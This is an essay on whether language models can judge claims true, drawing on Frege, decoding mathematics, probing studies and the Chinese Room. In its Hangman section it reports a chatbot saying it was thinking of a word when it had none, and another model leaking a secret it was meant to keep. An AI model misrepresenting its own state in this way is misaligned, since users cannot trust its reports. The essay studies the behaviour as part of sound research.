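# Selecting an answer and judging it true: whether artificial systems can judge

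## Understanding a claim, judging it true, and saying it

Judgement, as philosophers and logicians use the word, is the mental act of taking something to be true. People judge, for example, that the milk has gone off, that a witness is lying, or that a number divides by 7. Whether a machine could do this was once a matter of speculation, but large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made the question more pressing because they produce sentences that look like the ones people use to report their judgements.

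Suppose a user types "Is 91 prime?" and a model prints "No". The answer is right, because a prime number has no divisors except 1 and itself, and 91 = 7 × 13. A person who says "No" here has usually tried dividing by 7, or remembers somebody else doing it, and now holds that 91 is not prime. The model has selected one word out of the many it could have printed. Selection is any process that ends with one candidate out of several, whether or not anything understands the candidates, so a coin toss counts. What would have to be added to the selection of "No" to make it a judgement that 91 is not prime?

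### Frege's three steps

Most discussions of judgement start from *Der Gedanke* ("The Thought"), a 1918 essay by the German logician Gottlob Frege. Frege distinguished three things that ordinary talk does not separate: grasping a thought (thinking), acknowledging that it is true (judging), and making that judgement known (asserting). By a "thought" he meant what a sentence expresses, now usually called its content, rather than an episode in somebody's head. A thought in this sense is true or false regardless of who thinks it or whether anyone accepts it.

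Yes/no questions show that a person can understand a claim without judging it true. Anyone who asks whether 91 is prime must already grasp the whole content of the claim that it is. (The content of a question like "Which number is prime?" is incomplete until the question is answered.) The question "Is 91 prime?" and the statement "91 is prime" have the same content, but a person who makes the statement asserts that content, while a person who asks the question requests a verdict on it. Frege thought that science usually advances when someone grasps a thought of the kind a question expresses, investigates it, and only at the end recognises it as true.

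"No" is slightly trickier than "Yes", because it rejects the content of the question. Frege (1919), in *Negation*, argued that both answers involve the same act of judging, and that whoever answers "No" judges the opposite content to be true. Logic needs the word "not" anyway, for sentences that nobody is asserting, and once it has that word, a special act of denial is unnecessary. So if the model's "No" reports a judgement at all, it is the judgement that 91 is not prime, and the printed word expresses that content only together with the question above it.

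People can easily do one of these things without another. Many people understand the question of whether 91 is prime but have no idea of the answer. A pupil can work out the answer and keep quiet. An actor who declares on stage that 91 is prime asserts nothing, and he isn't lying even if he knows it is false. Frege compared stage assertion to stage thunder. Even when words have the form of an assertion, the speaker may not have asserted anything.

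### Content and force

Force is what someone does with a content, such as asserting it, asking it or supposing it. Sentences inside other sentences show most clearly that force and content differ. The words "91 is prime" occur in the true sentence "If 91 is prime, it has no factor 7", but a person who says the whole sentence has not claimed that 91 is prime. In Frege's courtroom example, a juror can accept that if the accused was in Rome when a murder happened, he is innocent of it, without knowing where the accused was or who committed the murder. The juror makes one judgement but grasps three thoughts, namely the "if" part, the "then" part and the whole.

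This matters for reasoning. From "If 91 is prime, it has no factor 7" and "91 has the factor 7" it follows that 91 is not prime. The argument works only if "91 is prime" has the same content in the opening line, where nobody asserts it, as in the conclusion, where the speaker denies it. If asserting were part of what the words meant, the opening line would already claim the very thing that the conclusion rejects. (Some recent philosophers dispute the picture and hold that sentences carry force by default, which an "if" or a question mark then suspends.)

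Frege had built the distinction into his notation much earlier, in the *Begriffsschrift* of 1879, whose first chapter is available in English in Geach and Black's *Translations from the Philosophical Writings of Gottlob Frege* (1952). A horizontal line, the content stroke, gathers whatever follows it into one content. A short vertical line at its left end, the judgement stroke, marks that the writer takes this content to be true. So

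— 91 is not prime

only sets out a circumstance for the reader to consider, draw consequences from or test, while

⊢ 91 is not prime

is a judgement. Some expressions cannot follow the strokes at all. "House" can't, and neither can "91", because there is nothing there to be true or false. A conditional gets a single judgement stroke in front of the whole. Given two contents there are four combinations of true and false, and the conditional rules out exactly one of them, in this case that 91 is prime and yet has the factor 7. A writer can rule out that combination without knowing which of the other three obtains. To get from "if B then A" to A itself, the writer needs a further line with its own judgement stroke, in which B stands as true.

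In a 1914 letter, the British mathematician Philip Jourdain asked Frege why logic should include the judgement stroke, a mark for a mental act. *Frege on Judgement and the Judging Agent* (van der Schaar, 2018) starts from Frege's reply. Frege conceded that judging is an inner mental process but insisted that an inference without judgement strokes on its premises would lack something essential. On van der Schaar's reading, the stroke shows a judgement rather than describing one. "John judges that snow is white" describes an event involving John. One can suppose that sentence or put it after an "if", like any other, so describing a judgement never amounts to making one.

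Adding the word "true" doesn't turn a sentence into a judgement either. In a 1906 fragment included in *Some Frege Passages from Late Fragments on Logic*, Frege remarked that "It is true that 2 is prime" adds nothing to "2 is prime". The actor can say both. Likewise, if the model prints "It is true that 91 is not prime", "I am convinced that 91 is not prime", or even a judgement stroke, it has only printed more text, and the same question arises about the longer answer as about the original "No". Whatever turns an output into a judgement must lie in what produces the output and in what happens around it.

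Van der Schaar also distinguishes judgement as seen from outside, an event that psychology can study, from judgement as the person judging knows it, which is the notion she thinks logic needs. Experiments on language models can only provide evidence about judgement as seen from outside. But everything anyone knows about other people's judgements also rests on such evidence, so this limit hardly counts against machines in particular.

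### Two senses of "recognise"

Asking whether a machine can "recognise" that 91 is not prime combines two questions. One is whether the machine recognises what "91 is not prime" means, for instance that being prime depends on a number's divisors, which Frege treats as part of grasping. The other is whether the machine recognises that the sentence is true, which Frege calls judging.

Both differ from sorting signs correctly. A program could consist of a table that pairs numerals with "Yes" or "No". It would sort 91 correctly every time, though nothing in it involves division. A correct "No" is therefore weak evidence of understanding until someone has ruled out such a table and more sophisticated programs of the same kind.

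A person can understand a claim without having a view on it, but can't judge it true without understanding it. Suppose a friend tells someone who knows no German that the sentence "Einundneunzig ist keine Primzahl" is true. She may well believe her friend, but she then believes only that a certain German sentence is true. She has not judged that 91 is not prime. So a critic who argues that language models never learn what words mean is denying both that they understand claims and that they judge them. Another critic could grant that the models understand claims but deny that they judge them, and an experiment that finds meaning represented inside a model would not refute this position.

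"Recognise" is also awkward because it implies success. Nobody can recognise that 91 is prime, because it isn't. Van der Schaar reports that Mark Textor reads Frege's notion of judgement in the same way, so that a person can acknowledge the truth of a thought only if the thought is true, and a wrong judgement is at most a failed attempt at judgement. She objects that Frege spoke of "pseudo-inference" when the premises are false, but never of pseudo-judgement when someone takes a falsehood to be true. Her reading is closer to ordinary usage, in which people often misjudge things. On her reading, a model that answered "Yes" might have judged wrongly, and errors alone don't show that no judgement took place.

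### From the Stoics to Jefferson

The distinction is much older than Frege. The Stoics, a Greek school that Zeno of Citium founded around 300 BC, held that the mind receives impressions, such as the impression that an oar in water is bent, and that an adult can then assent to them, reject them or withhold assent. They held people responsible for assenting because they thought assent is up to the person, while having the impression is not. Cicero reports that Zeno used to demonstrate the stages with his hand. An open palm stood for the impression, slightly bent fingers for assent, a fist for a secure grasp of the truth, and the other hand clamped over the fist for knowledge, which only the wise possess. The open palm and bent fingers correspond roughly to Frege's grasping and judging, though Frege had no interest in whether judging is voluntary, and later philosophers have disputed whether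 assent is a separate act.

Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon at Manchester, made a similar demand of computers in an address to the Royal College of Surgeons on 9 June 1949, published as Jefferson (1949), *The mind of mechanical man*. He knew that Manchester already had a working stored-program computer. He would not agree that "machine equals brain" until a machine could write a sonnet or a concerto out of thoughts and emotions, "not by the chance fall of symbols". The machine also had to "not only write it but know that it had written it" (quoted in Crosthwaite, *Clockwork Automata, Artificial Intelligence, and Why the Body of the Author Matters*).

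Jefferson required several things of a machine. Its words had to come from thought, so the "No" would have to result from a thought about 91. The machine also had to be aware of having written them. It might meet the first requirement without meeting the second. He wanted feelings too, including grief when its valves fuse, but it is hard to see why a view about 91 should require those. Jefferson's paper prompted Alan Turing to write "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), the source of the Turing test.

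### What a large language model is

"The chance fall of symbols" turns out to be a partly accurate description of how language models work. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give a plain account. A language model is an artificial neural network, that is, layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one:

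P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

Given the text "Is 91 prime?", the network assigns some probability to "No", some to "Yes", and some to other openings such as "91" or "Let". A separate procedure, the decoder, uses these probabilities to choose a token, often by a weighted random draw. The program adds the token to the text and runs the network again.

The weights come from training. In pretraining, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts them so that the network gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next in a body of text, often trillions of words long. The resulting network is good at continuing text and little else. It might follow "Is 91 prime?" with "Is 93 prime?", as a worksheet would. In posttraining, developers train it further on sample conversations and on responses that people have ranked, which favours helpful and honest answers. The most advanced models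 also learn to write out their working before they answer.

Concluding that a system with this history only predicts tokens, and so cannot reason, let alone judge, is an example of what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. The conclusion leaves out the later training and treats the objective that shaped the system as a complete description of what the system does. Millière and Buckner are equally wary of inferring from a system's correct answer that it has the competence that would explain the same answer in a person.

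Another question is what would be doing the judging. Philosophers distinguish descriptions of a whole thinker, at the personal level, from descriptions of processes inside one, at the subpersonal level. When a woman recognises her brother across the street, cells in her visual cortex respond to edges and contrasts, but none of them recognises anybody. Similarly, a pattern of activity inside a model might track whether a number has divisors and raise the probability of "No", which would be a subpersonal fact. According to Millière and Buckner, the more demanding accounts of reasoning place it at the personal level, where a subject changes her mind for reasons. Other philosophers, they say, think this makes reasoning too intellectual and look instead for the right sort of transitions between representations inside the system.

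Inspecting the hardware won't settle whether an artificial system can judge. In a fragment of 1897, Frege compared the movement of molecules in his own brain to an eddy in a river. Neither is true or false; they are "simply processes". Someone who finds only arithmetic in a chip has found the same kind of thing Frege expected to find in a brain. The harder problem with a language model is to identify the whole thinker, which could be the file of weights, a single running conversation, or the assistant character that posttraining has produced.

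### What endorsement might add to selection

To endorse a claim is to accept it as one's own view, and philosophers disagree about what this takes beyond producing the claim. Understanding seems necessary, so the model would have to grasp what "prime" means. But understanding can't be enough if Frege is right about questions, since someone who asks whether 91 is prime understands the claim as well as someone who answers. Another proposal is that the thinker must take reasons as reasons. The model would have to settle on "No" because it took 7 × 13 = 91 to show that 91 is not prime, and merely displaying the factorisation before the answer would not be enough. Others hold that judging requires self-consciousness, so that whoever judges knows, in judging, that this is what they think. This is close to Jefferson's demand for a machine that knows what it has written.

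Answerability depends on a person's dealings with others rather than on what goes on in their head. A person who says "No" can be asked "Why?" and has to defend the answer or take it back. Another view is that judging also requires caring about the truth. The question is then whether getting 91 right matters to the model at all, or whether "Yes" would have served just as well if the user had seemed to prefer it.

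The remaining possibility is that endorsement is just selection organised in the right way. On this view, if the process that produces "No" connects in the right way with what the system stores, infers and does next, then the system has judged that 91 is not prime, and has done the same kind of thing as the person who tried dividing by 7.

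## How a language model selects an answer

Selection, as defined above, needs only a set of candidates and a rule for picking one. The rule may use facts about the candidates, chance, or both, and it need not involve truth.

A language model selects its reply one token at a time, and the candidates for each selection are the tokens in its vocabulary. A long reply takes hundreds of selections. The reply "No" takes two, one for the word and one to end the reply.

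### From scores to a word

The network's last step is to give every token in the vocabulary a score, which can be any positive or negative number. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If token i has the score zᵢ, then

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, and the sum is over all tokens. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. T is the temperature, a positive number that the model's operator can set.

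Suppose that after "Is 91 prime?" the network gives "No" a score of 2 and "Yes" a score of 1, and scores every other token too low to matter. At temperature 1, the probability of "No" is e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.39 / 10.11, or about 0.73, which leaves 0.27 for "Yes". Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same result.

Lowering the temperature widens the gap and raising it narrows the gap, but neither changes which answer is more probable. At temperature 0.5, the gap of 1 becomes 2, and the probabilities become 0.88 and 0.12. At temperature 2, the gap becomes 0.5, and the probabilities become 0.62 and 0.38.

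The decoder then has to produce a word. Greedy decoding takes the token with the highest probability, so here it always prints "No". Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so at temperature 1 it prints "Yes" in about 27 runs out of 100. Developers can also run the model several times and take a majority vote. With five samples at temperature 1, "No" wins if it comes up three, four or five times, and the chance of that is

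10 × 0.731³ × 0.269² + 5 × 0.731⁴ × 0.269 + 0.731⁵ ≈ 0.875

| How the system picks | Chance that it answers "No" |
|---|---|
| One sample, temperature 2 | 62% |
| One sample, temperature 1 | 73% |
| Majority of five samples, temperature 1 | 87.5% |
| One sample, temperature 0.5 | 88% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% |

Voting makes the system more accurate only on questions where the network already leans the right way. With the two scores swapped, the same vote would produce "Yes" 87.5% of the time. (Some systems have a separate program, a verifier, pick among the candidates instead.)

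### Which part chose?

In every row of the table, the network receives the same question and computes the same scores, 2 and 1. Whether the user reads "No" or "Yes" depends on a setting and sometimes on random numbers, neither of which has anything to do with 91. Which part of the system, if any, chose the answer?

Strictly speaking, the network doesn't select an answer, though it looks like the obvious candidate because it contains everything in the system that bears on 91 in particular. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) defines a large language model as a language together with a probability measure, which assigns a probability to every finite sequence of words but doesn't select one. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, describes the software in the same way. What he calls the bare-bones model only returns probabilities, and does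 nothing until somebody builds it into a larger system, with an inner loop that samples from it to produce a reply and an outer loop that alternates between the user's turns and the system's.

The decoder picks the answer, but it can't distinguish 91 from 97. It receives a list of numbers and returns a position on the list, and it works the same way whatever the positions stand for. Under greedy decoding it just takes the largest number, but this is no reason to credit the network with the choice, because the network's state is the same when the decoder samples. If that state amounted to a judgement that 91 is not prime, the system would contradict its own judgement in more than a quarter of its runs at temperature 1, without lying or malfunctioning.

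That leaves the whole system of network, decoder and loops, which certainly selected "No". The random draw doesn't settle whether it also judged. Suppose a woman leans towards thinking that 91 is not prime but lets a die decide what she says. If the die makes her say "Yes", she has not judged that 91 is prime. Now suppose that, while she hesitates, random noise in her nerve cells leads her to think that 91 is prime. She now holds a view that she will rely on later, so she has judged, although badly.

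Like the die, the decoder's draw happens outside the part of the system that deals with 91. It can still affect what comes next, as the noise can, because the network computes the rest of the reply from text that includes the drawn word. If the draw ever gives the system a view, the evidence will be in how the system continues after that word.

### What a prompt asks

The 0.73 is, strictly, the probability that the word "No" comes next, not the model's confidence that 91 is not prime. Shanahan (2022) uses this difference in *Talking About Large Language Models* to explain what people are doing when they prompt a model. When someone types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and the model continues with "Neil Armstrong", Shanahan argues that the person has, in an important sense, asked which words are most likely to follow that sequence, given the statistics of the vast public stock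 of English text, rather than asked about the Moon. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer to that question, as is "the Shire" after "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to", although the first reports a fact about the world and the second a fact about a novel. That distinction matters a great deal to the reader but does not show in what the bare model does.

On this account, a language model given "Is 91 prime?" predicts which words tend to follow those words. "No" is probably a good prediction as well as the correct answer, because 91 is a favourite example of a number that looks prime and isn't. The 0.27 probability for "Yes" might reflect something like doubt about 91, or it might equally reflect the many people who get 91 wrong. In the second case, even a network that could divide perfectly would give "Yes" some probability, because it predicts what people write.

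In Shanahan's view, posttraining only slightly changes the question that a prompt puts to the model. The question becomes which words, out of those that users and paid raters would most approve of, are most likely to come next.

He concludes that the bare model "is not in the business of making judgements". He calls it a category mistake to confuse knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" with knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Similarly, anybody can know that "little" comes after "Twinkle, twinkle" in the nursery rhyme, but "twinkle twinkle little" is not a claim that anybody could know to be true.

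This argument shows convincingly that a likely continuation is different from a known fact, but it is less convincing as a case that a system built to find likely continuations can't be working out facts. A pupil in an exam has to write whatever the examiner will mark as correct, and the best way to do this is often to solve the problem. Likewise, if the number in the question is so large that nobody has ever written about it, a network would presumably need something that works like division to predict the right answer reliably. Shanahan considers a similar reply and answers that whatever mechanisms the network has learned, they cannot in themselves be sensitive to truth, because the network has no access to an external reality against which to measure its words.

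That answer fits the Burundi example better than the example of 91, because nobody has to observe the world to find out that 7 divides 91. Shanahan himself says that whether these systems reason is harder to settle than whether they have beliefs. He points out that whether an inference is valid doesn't depend on what its premises are about, so a system's lack of contact with the world doesn't show that it can't reason. He worries instead that a system that completes patterns isn't guaranteed to follow logic.

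In the later note, Shanahan objects to readers who took him to mean that chatbots are *just* next-token predictors and therefore cannot have beliefs. He says he was asking when the word "belief" is appropriate, and he thinks it becomes more appropriate as a system gains ways of finding things out. A plain chatbot can't look at a pot to see whether it is full. A chatbot that can look at images, retrieve web pages or run code is closer to the creatures for whom people use the word. By this standard, the word is more appropriate for a chatbot that can run a short program to divide 91 by 7 than for one that can only print text, even if both contain the same network.

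### When a model settles

A one-word reply leaves almost no time for an answer to form, but when a model writes out its working first, the answer could become fixed at any point along the way. Stopping the model halfway and letting it finish again cannot reveal that point under greedy decoding, because the decoder takes the same highest-scoring tokens as before and reproduces the same ending, even if other tokens scored nearly as high.

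Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, measured the network's leaning directly. They gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, simple sums to do in a fixed five-line format. In the basic version the model had to say whether a + b + c + d is even. It wrote the two partial sums, the total, the word "even" or "odd", and on the last line "Verdict: yes" or "Verdict: no". At every token before the verdict, the researchers computed how probable the network made each of the two possible endings, and took the difference of the logarithms:

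δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

This number is the log-odds of "yes" against "no". It is positive when the network gives "yes" a higher probability than "no", and negative when it gives "yes" a lower one. In the 91 example it is the difference between the scores, 1 − 2 = −1. When an answer has several wordings, the method adds their probabilities before taking the logarithm.

The researchers dated the model's commitment to the earliest token at which δ favoured the eventual answer by at least 2, provided that δ never favoured the other answer between then and the verdict. A margin of 2 corresponds to a probability of 0.88. The imaginary model with scores of 2 and 1 would not count as committed, though greedy decoding would make it answer "No" every time. The lead is the number of tokens between commitment and the first readable sign of the answer. The researchers tried the basic version and three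 variants: one with different wording and line labels, one in which the model answered "affirmative" or "negative", and one that asked whether a + b is greater than c + d.

| Question | Runs | Answer readable at token (mean) | Mean lead in tokens | Mean lead in a stricter rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sum even? | 96 | 43 | 17.4 | 3.5 |
| Same question, reworded | 96 | 54 | 19.7 | 4.7 |
| Same question, "affirmative" or "negative" | 96 | 41 | 17.2 | 4.2 |
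| Is a + b greater than c + d? | 64 | 37 | 31.1 | 13.7 |

In the main runs, the preference settled an average of 17 to 31 tokens before anyone could read the answer. In the comparison task, it settled only about five tokens into the reply.

Any lead is at least one token long by definition, so the fact that all the leads are positive means little, and the finding depends on their length. The averages also overstate the typical lead in the three versions about even sums, where the median was only 9 or 10 tokens. In the rerun, which used templates that left no doubt about where the answer began, the leads fell to between 3.5 and 13.7 tokens. In the basic format, little more than a line break and the label "Verdict:" separates the word "even" or "odd" from the answer. If the rerun kept that order, a lead of three or four tokens may only mean that the network favoured the right verdict once the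 model had written down the parity, which would be unremarkable.

The commitment time also depends on hindsight. In the basic version, δ changed sign about four times per run on average. Zhang and colleagues tried a simple rule that counted the model as committed once δ reached 2 and had kept its sign for three tokens. The rule predicted the eventual answer only 52% of the time, which is about chance, compared with 95% in the comparison task. Rules tuned on some runs of the stricter version did well on its other runs, so an observer can sometimes detect commitment as it happens, but a large δ at one moment doesn't prove that the model has committed.

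The comparison task is also the one the model sometimes got wrong, with 10 wrong answers out of 64. In 8 of these cases, δ settled on the wrong answer before the model printed it, on average 18.6 tokens ahead. So δ tracks the answer the model is going to print, whether or not that answer is true. δ settled earlier on right answers, on average 32.9 tokens ahead, and ended with larger margins, but eight wrong answers are too few to conclude much from this difference.

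The researchers also did not show that the preference controls the answer. They pushed the network's internal activity in the direction associated with a higher or lower δ. Their strongest push moved δ by 0.115 on average, while the typical distance from the tipping point was about 2.6, and none of the answers in a small test changed. They describe δ as a forecast over a specified list of endings and say it isn't an unrestricted measure of belief.

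### Hangman without a word

Zhang and colleagues found a preference that exists before the model prints it, but a model can also report a choice it hasn't made. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) considers a game of 20 questions in which a chatbot agrees to think of an object, but doesn't choose one, while the user guesses. The chatbot gives answers that fit its earlier ones, and each answer narrows the range of objects that could still be the secret. If the user gives up, asks for the object and then has the chatbot generate that reply again, it will sometimes name a different object that also fits the answers, whereas an honest player who had chosen an object at the start would name the same one each time.

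Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, based an experiment on this observation. In Hangman, the host thinks of a word, shows a blank for each letter, and fills in the letters that the player guesses correctly. The researchers had language models play host against a simple program that guessed letters. After four turns, they copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch, they asked the host to reveal its word. In the others, they asked whether the word was a particular candidate. There were five candidates, including the revealed word, and all of them fitted the game so far. The host passed if it said yes to the word it had revealed and no to the other four.

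The experiment covered two sizes each of two open model families, GPT-OSS and Qwen3, with 50 games per combination and a temperature of 0.3. When the models saw only the public conversation, they passed between 2% and 12% of the time. Failing hosts might confirm several words at once, deny the word they had just revealed in another branch, or deny every candidate. Four existing memory systems for chatbots did no better overall, passing between 0% and 14% of the time. These systems store and retrieve what has come up in the conversation, which had never included the secret word.

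A short proof explains the failure. Suppose the conversation shows six blanks, which fit both "galaxy" and "jungle", and the player asks for an A. The host must say yes if they picked "galaxy" and no if they picked "jungle". A model that computes its reply from the public conversation alone has the same chance of saying yes in both cases, so it can't be right in both.

The proof doesn't cover a host that plays "planet" in every game, which would need no memory because it could work out its word afresh at each turn. It covers only hosts whose word could have been different in a game that looks the same so far. GPT-OSS-120B came fairly close to the exception, as it revealed "planet" more often than any other word, but it still passed only 12% of its games without a memory, so a strong habit of choosing "planet" evidently can't replace one.

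The remedy was a short private note, which in the most successful design the model rewrote after each reply. A program then put the note into the next prompt, where the player couldn't see it. In one game, the note listed the word "puzzle", the letters guessed and the lives left. With this design, the four models passed 76%, 98%, 92% and 100% of their Hangman games. Keeping all of the model's hidden reasoning from turn to turn also worked, with pass rates of 82% to 98%, but it used about ten times as much text.

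Results varied more when the model played a patient with a secret illness and a medical student asked about symptoms. With the note, the scores were 70%, 96%, 18% and 56%. The model that scored 18% tended to reveal the illness, so storing the secret in a note didn't ensure that the model withheld it from the student.

Baldelli and colleagues also tested three commercial chatbots in November 2025, but with only one game each, which amounts to a demonstration. ChatGPT, then running GPT-5.1, wrote that it was thinking of a word, displayed five blanks and wrote that the word contained no A. When the researchers asked whether the word was written down anywhere, its answer was that it had no word and that its earlier claim had been role-play. Gemini 3 displayed a summary of its reasoning, in which the secret word changed from "GALAXY" in the first turn to "JUNGLE" in the next, when the chatbot's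 reply to the player was that there was no A.

In the "GALAXY" episode, the system picked a word and then lost it, because standard chat interfaces discard the hidden reasoning between turns. Discarding it is a product design choice, which the private note reverses.

A model doesn't need a note in the same way for 91, because it can answer "No" today and arrive at "No" again tomorrow from the question alone. People don't keep a record of most of what they think about arithmetic either. But nothing in the rules of Hangman favours "galaxy" over "jungle", so a host that has lost its word can't arrive at it again. The failure at Hangman is therefore evidence against the idea that these systems keep arbitrary decisions in mind without a record, but much weaker evidence against their having stable views on matters with a right answer.

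### What "commitment" means in these studies

When a person commits to a claim, she usually takes on some responsibility for it. In the work on yes/no verdicts, a model is committed if one of two listed endings becomes more probable than the other by a set margin and stays ahead until the model prints it. A model hosting Hangman is committed if all its replies fit a single word. A model can meet either definition without taking anything to be true. The host's secret word, such as "puzzle", can't be true or false, and the host has to stick to it only because it is the word in its notes.

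The settled wrong answers in the comparison task don't rule out judgement, at least if people can judge wrongly. Someone who has firmly misjudged a sum will also lean towards the wrong answer well before she gives it. A measure of her leanings would track her eventual answer rather than the correct one, just as δ tracks the model's.

Frege's example of the actor provides the better reason not to equate a stable preference with endorsement. An actor whose next line is "Yes, 91 is prime" settled on that line long before he walked on stage. If researchers could compute δ for him during the rest of the scene, they would find it large and steady well before he says "Yes", although he is asserting nothing. A sincere speaker could produce exactly the same measurements. But the actor's "Yes" depends on the script, while the sincere speaker's depends on what she thinks about 91 and would change if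 she noticed the factor 7.

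## Recognising what a sentence means

A parrot can say "No" when asked whether 91 is prime, and so can a person who has never heard of prime numbers. Neither of them judges that 91 is not prime, because neither understands the claim. Do language models understand any of the claims they produce?

### Swift's engine

Jonathan Swift imagined a text generator in *Gulliver's Travels* (1726). At the academy of Lagado, Gulliver meets a professor who has built a wooden frame filled with small blocks that carry all the words of the language. Forty pupils turn iron handles to shuffle the words. Thirty-six of them then read through the lines, and wherever they find three or four words that might make part of a sentence, they dictate them to the other four. The professor has several large volumes of these broken sentences and plans to piece them together into a complete account of the arts and sciences.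 He says that the most ignorant person could use his engine to write books on philosophy, law or mathematics without any talent or study.

The frame and the pupils both select. Each turn of the handles produces one arrangement of words out of a vast number, and the pupils then keep a few fragments of it. But only the pupils need to know the language, and any sense in the professor's volumes is there because they could read.

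Suppose the professor replaces his readers with a second machine, which keeps the fragments that resemble passages in existing books. If the machine is good enough, it will fill the same volumes. A language model is a little like the frame and this second machine combined, since its network gives a lower probability to words that make no sense together than to words that do. It sorts strings of words much as the pupils did. The pupils could do this because they understood the words, but it doesn't follow that anything that sorts them equally well must understand them.

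### Searle's Chinese Room

The American philosopher John Searle devised the best-known argument that a machine could sort signs perfectly without understanding them. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) attacks what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things. It immediately targets a kind of program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. If a story said that a man's hamburger arrived burnt and that he stormed out of the restaurant without paying, the program could answer, when asked, that he didn't eat the hamburger. The story never says this, but the program also contained general information about restaurants, which allowed it to give that answer.

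Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules, in English, for which Chinese symbols to hand back in response to others. The rules identify the symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and the symbols he hands back answers. Eventually the rules and his skill at following them become so good that nobody outside can distinguish his answers from a native speaker's. He also answers questions in English about English stories equally well, but he understands only the English stories, questions and answers.

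Step by step, the argument is:

1. A program is a set of rules for manipulating symbols according to their shapes.
2. Searle could follow any such program for Chinese and give the answers that a native speaker would give.
3. He would still not understand any Chinese.
4. So following a program is not enough for understanding, however good the answers are.
5. A computer running the same program has nothing relevant that Searle lacks.
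6. So the computer doesn't understand Chinese just because it runs the program.

In Searle's summary, symbol manipulation has "only a syntax but no semantics", meaning that it has rules for arranging signs, but the signs are not about anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains that his wider target was functionalism, the view that something is a mental state because of its causal role, whether neurons or transistors play that role.

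Suppose someone passes the question "Is 91 prime?" into the room in Chinese, and Searle passes back the symbol for "No". His rules might pair that question with that reply. Or they might take him through many steps that amount to dividing 91 by 2, 3, 5 and 7, so that he finds the factor without knowing he has done arithmetic. The second set of rules is much more impressive, because it would also work for numbers its writers never considered. But Searle would understand equally little in both cases, and he thought only that mattered. His argument also applies to language models, because a person with a list of the weights and an enormous amount of time could do the network's calculations by hand without learning what the question was.

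Few people dispute that Searle would not understand Chinese. In the "systems reply", critics at Berkeley argued that he is only one part of a system, along with the rules, the stock of symbols and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands. Similarly, a chatbot's decoder knowing nothing about 91 doesn't show that the chatbot knows nothing about it. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese.

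A defender might say that Searle now has two subsystems in his head, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle replied that the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". The only reason to say that the Chinese one understands is that it gives the right answers, and the thought experiment was meant to cast doubt on whether right answers show understanding. He added that by such a lax standard his stomach would understand things too, since at some level of description it also processes information.

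Searle is right that the systems reply doesn't show that the system understands anything, but his answer to it isn't conclusive either. People are unaware of much that happens in their heads, so his not understanding Chinese doesn't prove that nothing in him does. His comparison with the stomach is also poor, because nobody has found a way to read a stomach's output as sensible answers to new questions. The Chinese Room shows that whoever carries out a program need not understand what the program is about, but it doesn't rule out that the process as a whole involves understanding.

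Critics at Yale instead proposed the "robot reply", which puts the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs so that its symbols are connected to hamburgers as well as to other symbols. Searle first pointed out that they had conceded that manipulating symbols isn't enough for understanding. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this, and he still can't understand any of the symbols.

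The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* links the robot reply to causal theories of reference, which hold that what a word refers to depends on its causal connections with things in the world. On these theories, the symbol for "hamburger" might refer to hamburgers even if Searle has no idea where the symbol came from, but then it would have a meaning that nobody in the room knew.

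Searle thought that nonliving things could understand. He said that brains are machines, that an artificial copy of a brain with the same causal powers would understand, and that other kinds of chemistry might work too. He denied only that running a program could be enough by itself. But he never explained which causal powers produce understanding, so his argument gives no test for telling whether a given machine has them.

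### Plus and quus

Searle took for granted that there is a fact about which rules he is following. Saul Kripke, another American philosopher, questioned this in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Feser (2013), in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, sets out his puzzle clearly. Imagine a man who has never added numbers as large as 57. (Everyone has some limit, and the number doesn't matter.) He now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic asks how he knows that in the past he used "plus" to mean addition rather than another function, "quus":

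x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum he has done fits both addition and quus. If he meant quus all along, he ought to answer 5. Remembering that he thought "I mean addition" doesn't help him, because the sceptic can ask what he meant by "addition".

The obvious response is that he was always disposed to say 125. Similarly, one might say that a calculator adds because of how it is built to respond. Kripke objected, first, that such dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that a person would die, or a machine would wear out, before reaching the end, so the dispositions fit addition but also fit functions that differ from it only for numbers of that size. Second, they include dispositions to make mistakes. People forget to carry, and gears slip. If a machine computed whatever function matched its actual behaviour, then a machine whose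 gears always slipped in the same place would be computing some other function flawlessly, and nothing would ever count as a malfunction. Kripke thought that to call the slip a malfunction, we must appeal to what the designer intended, because the machine alone doesn't determine what it is supposed to do.

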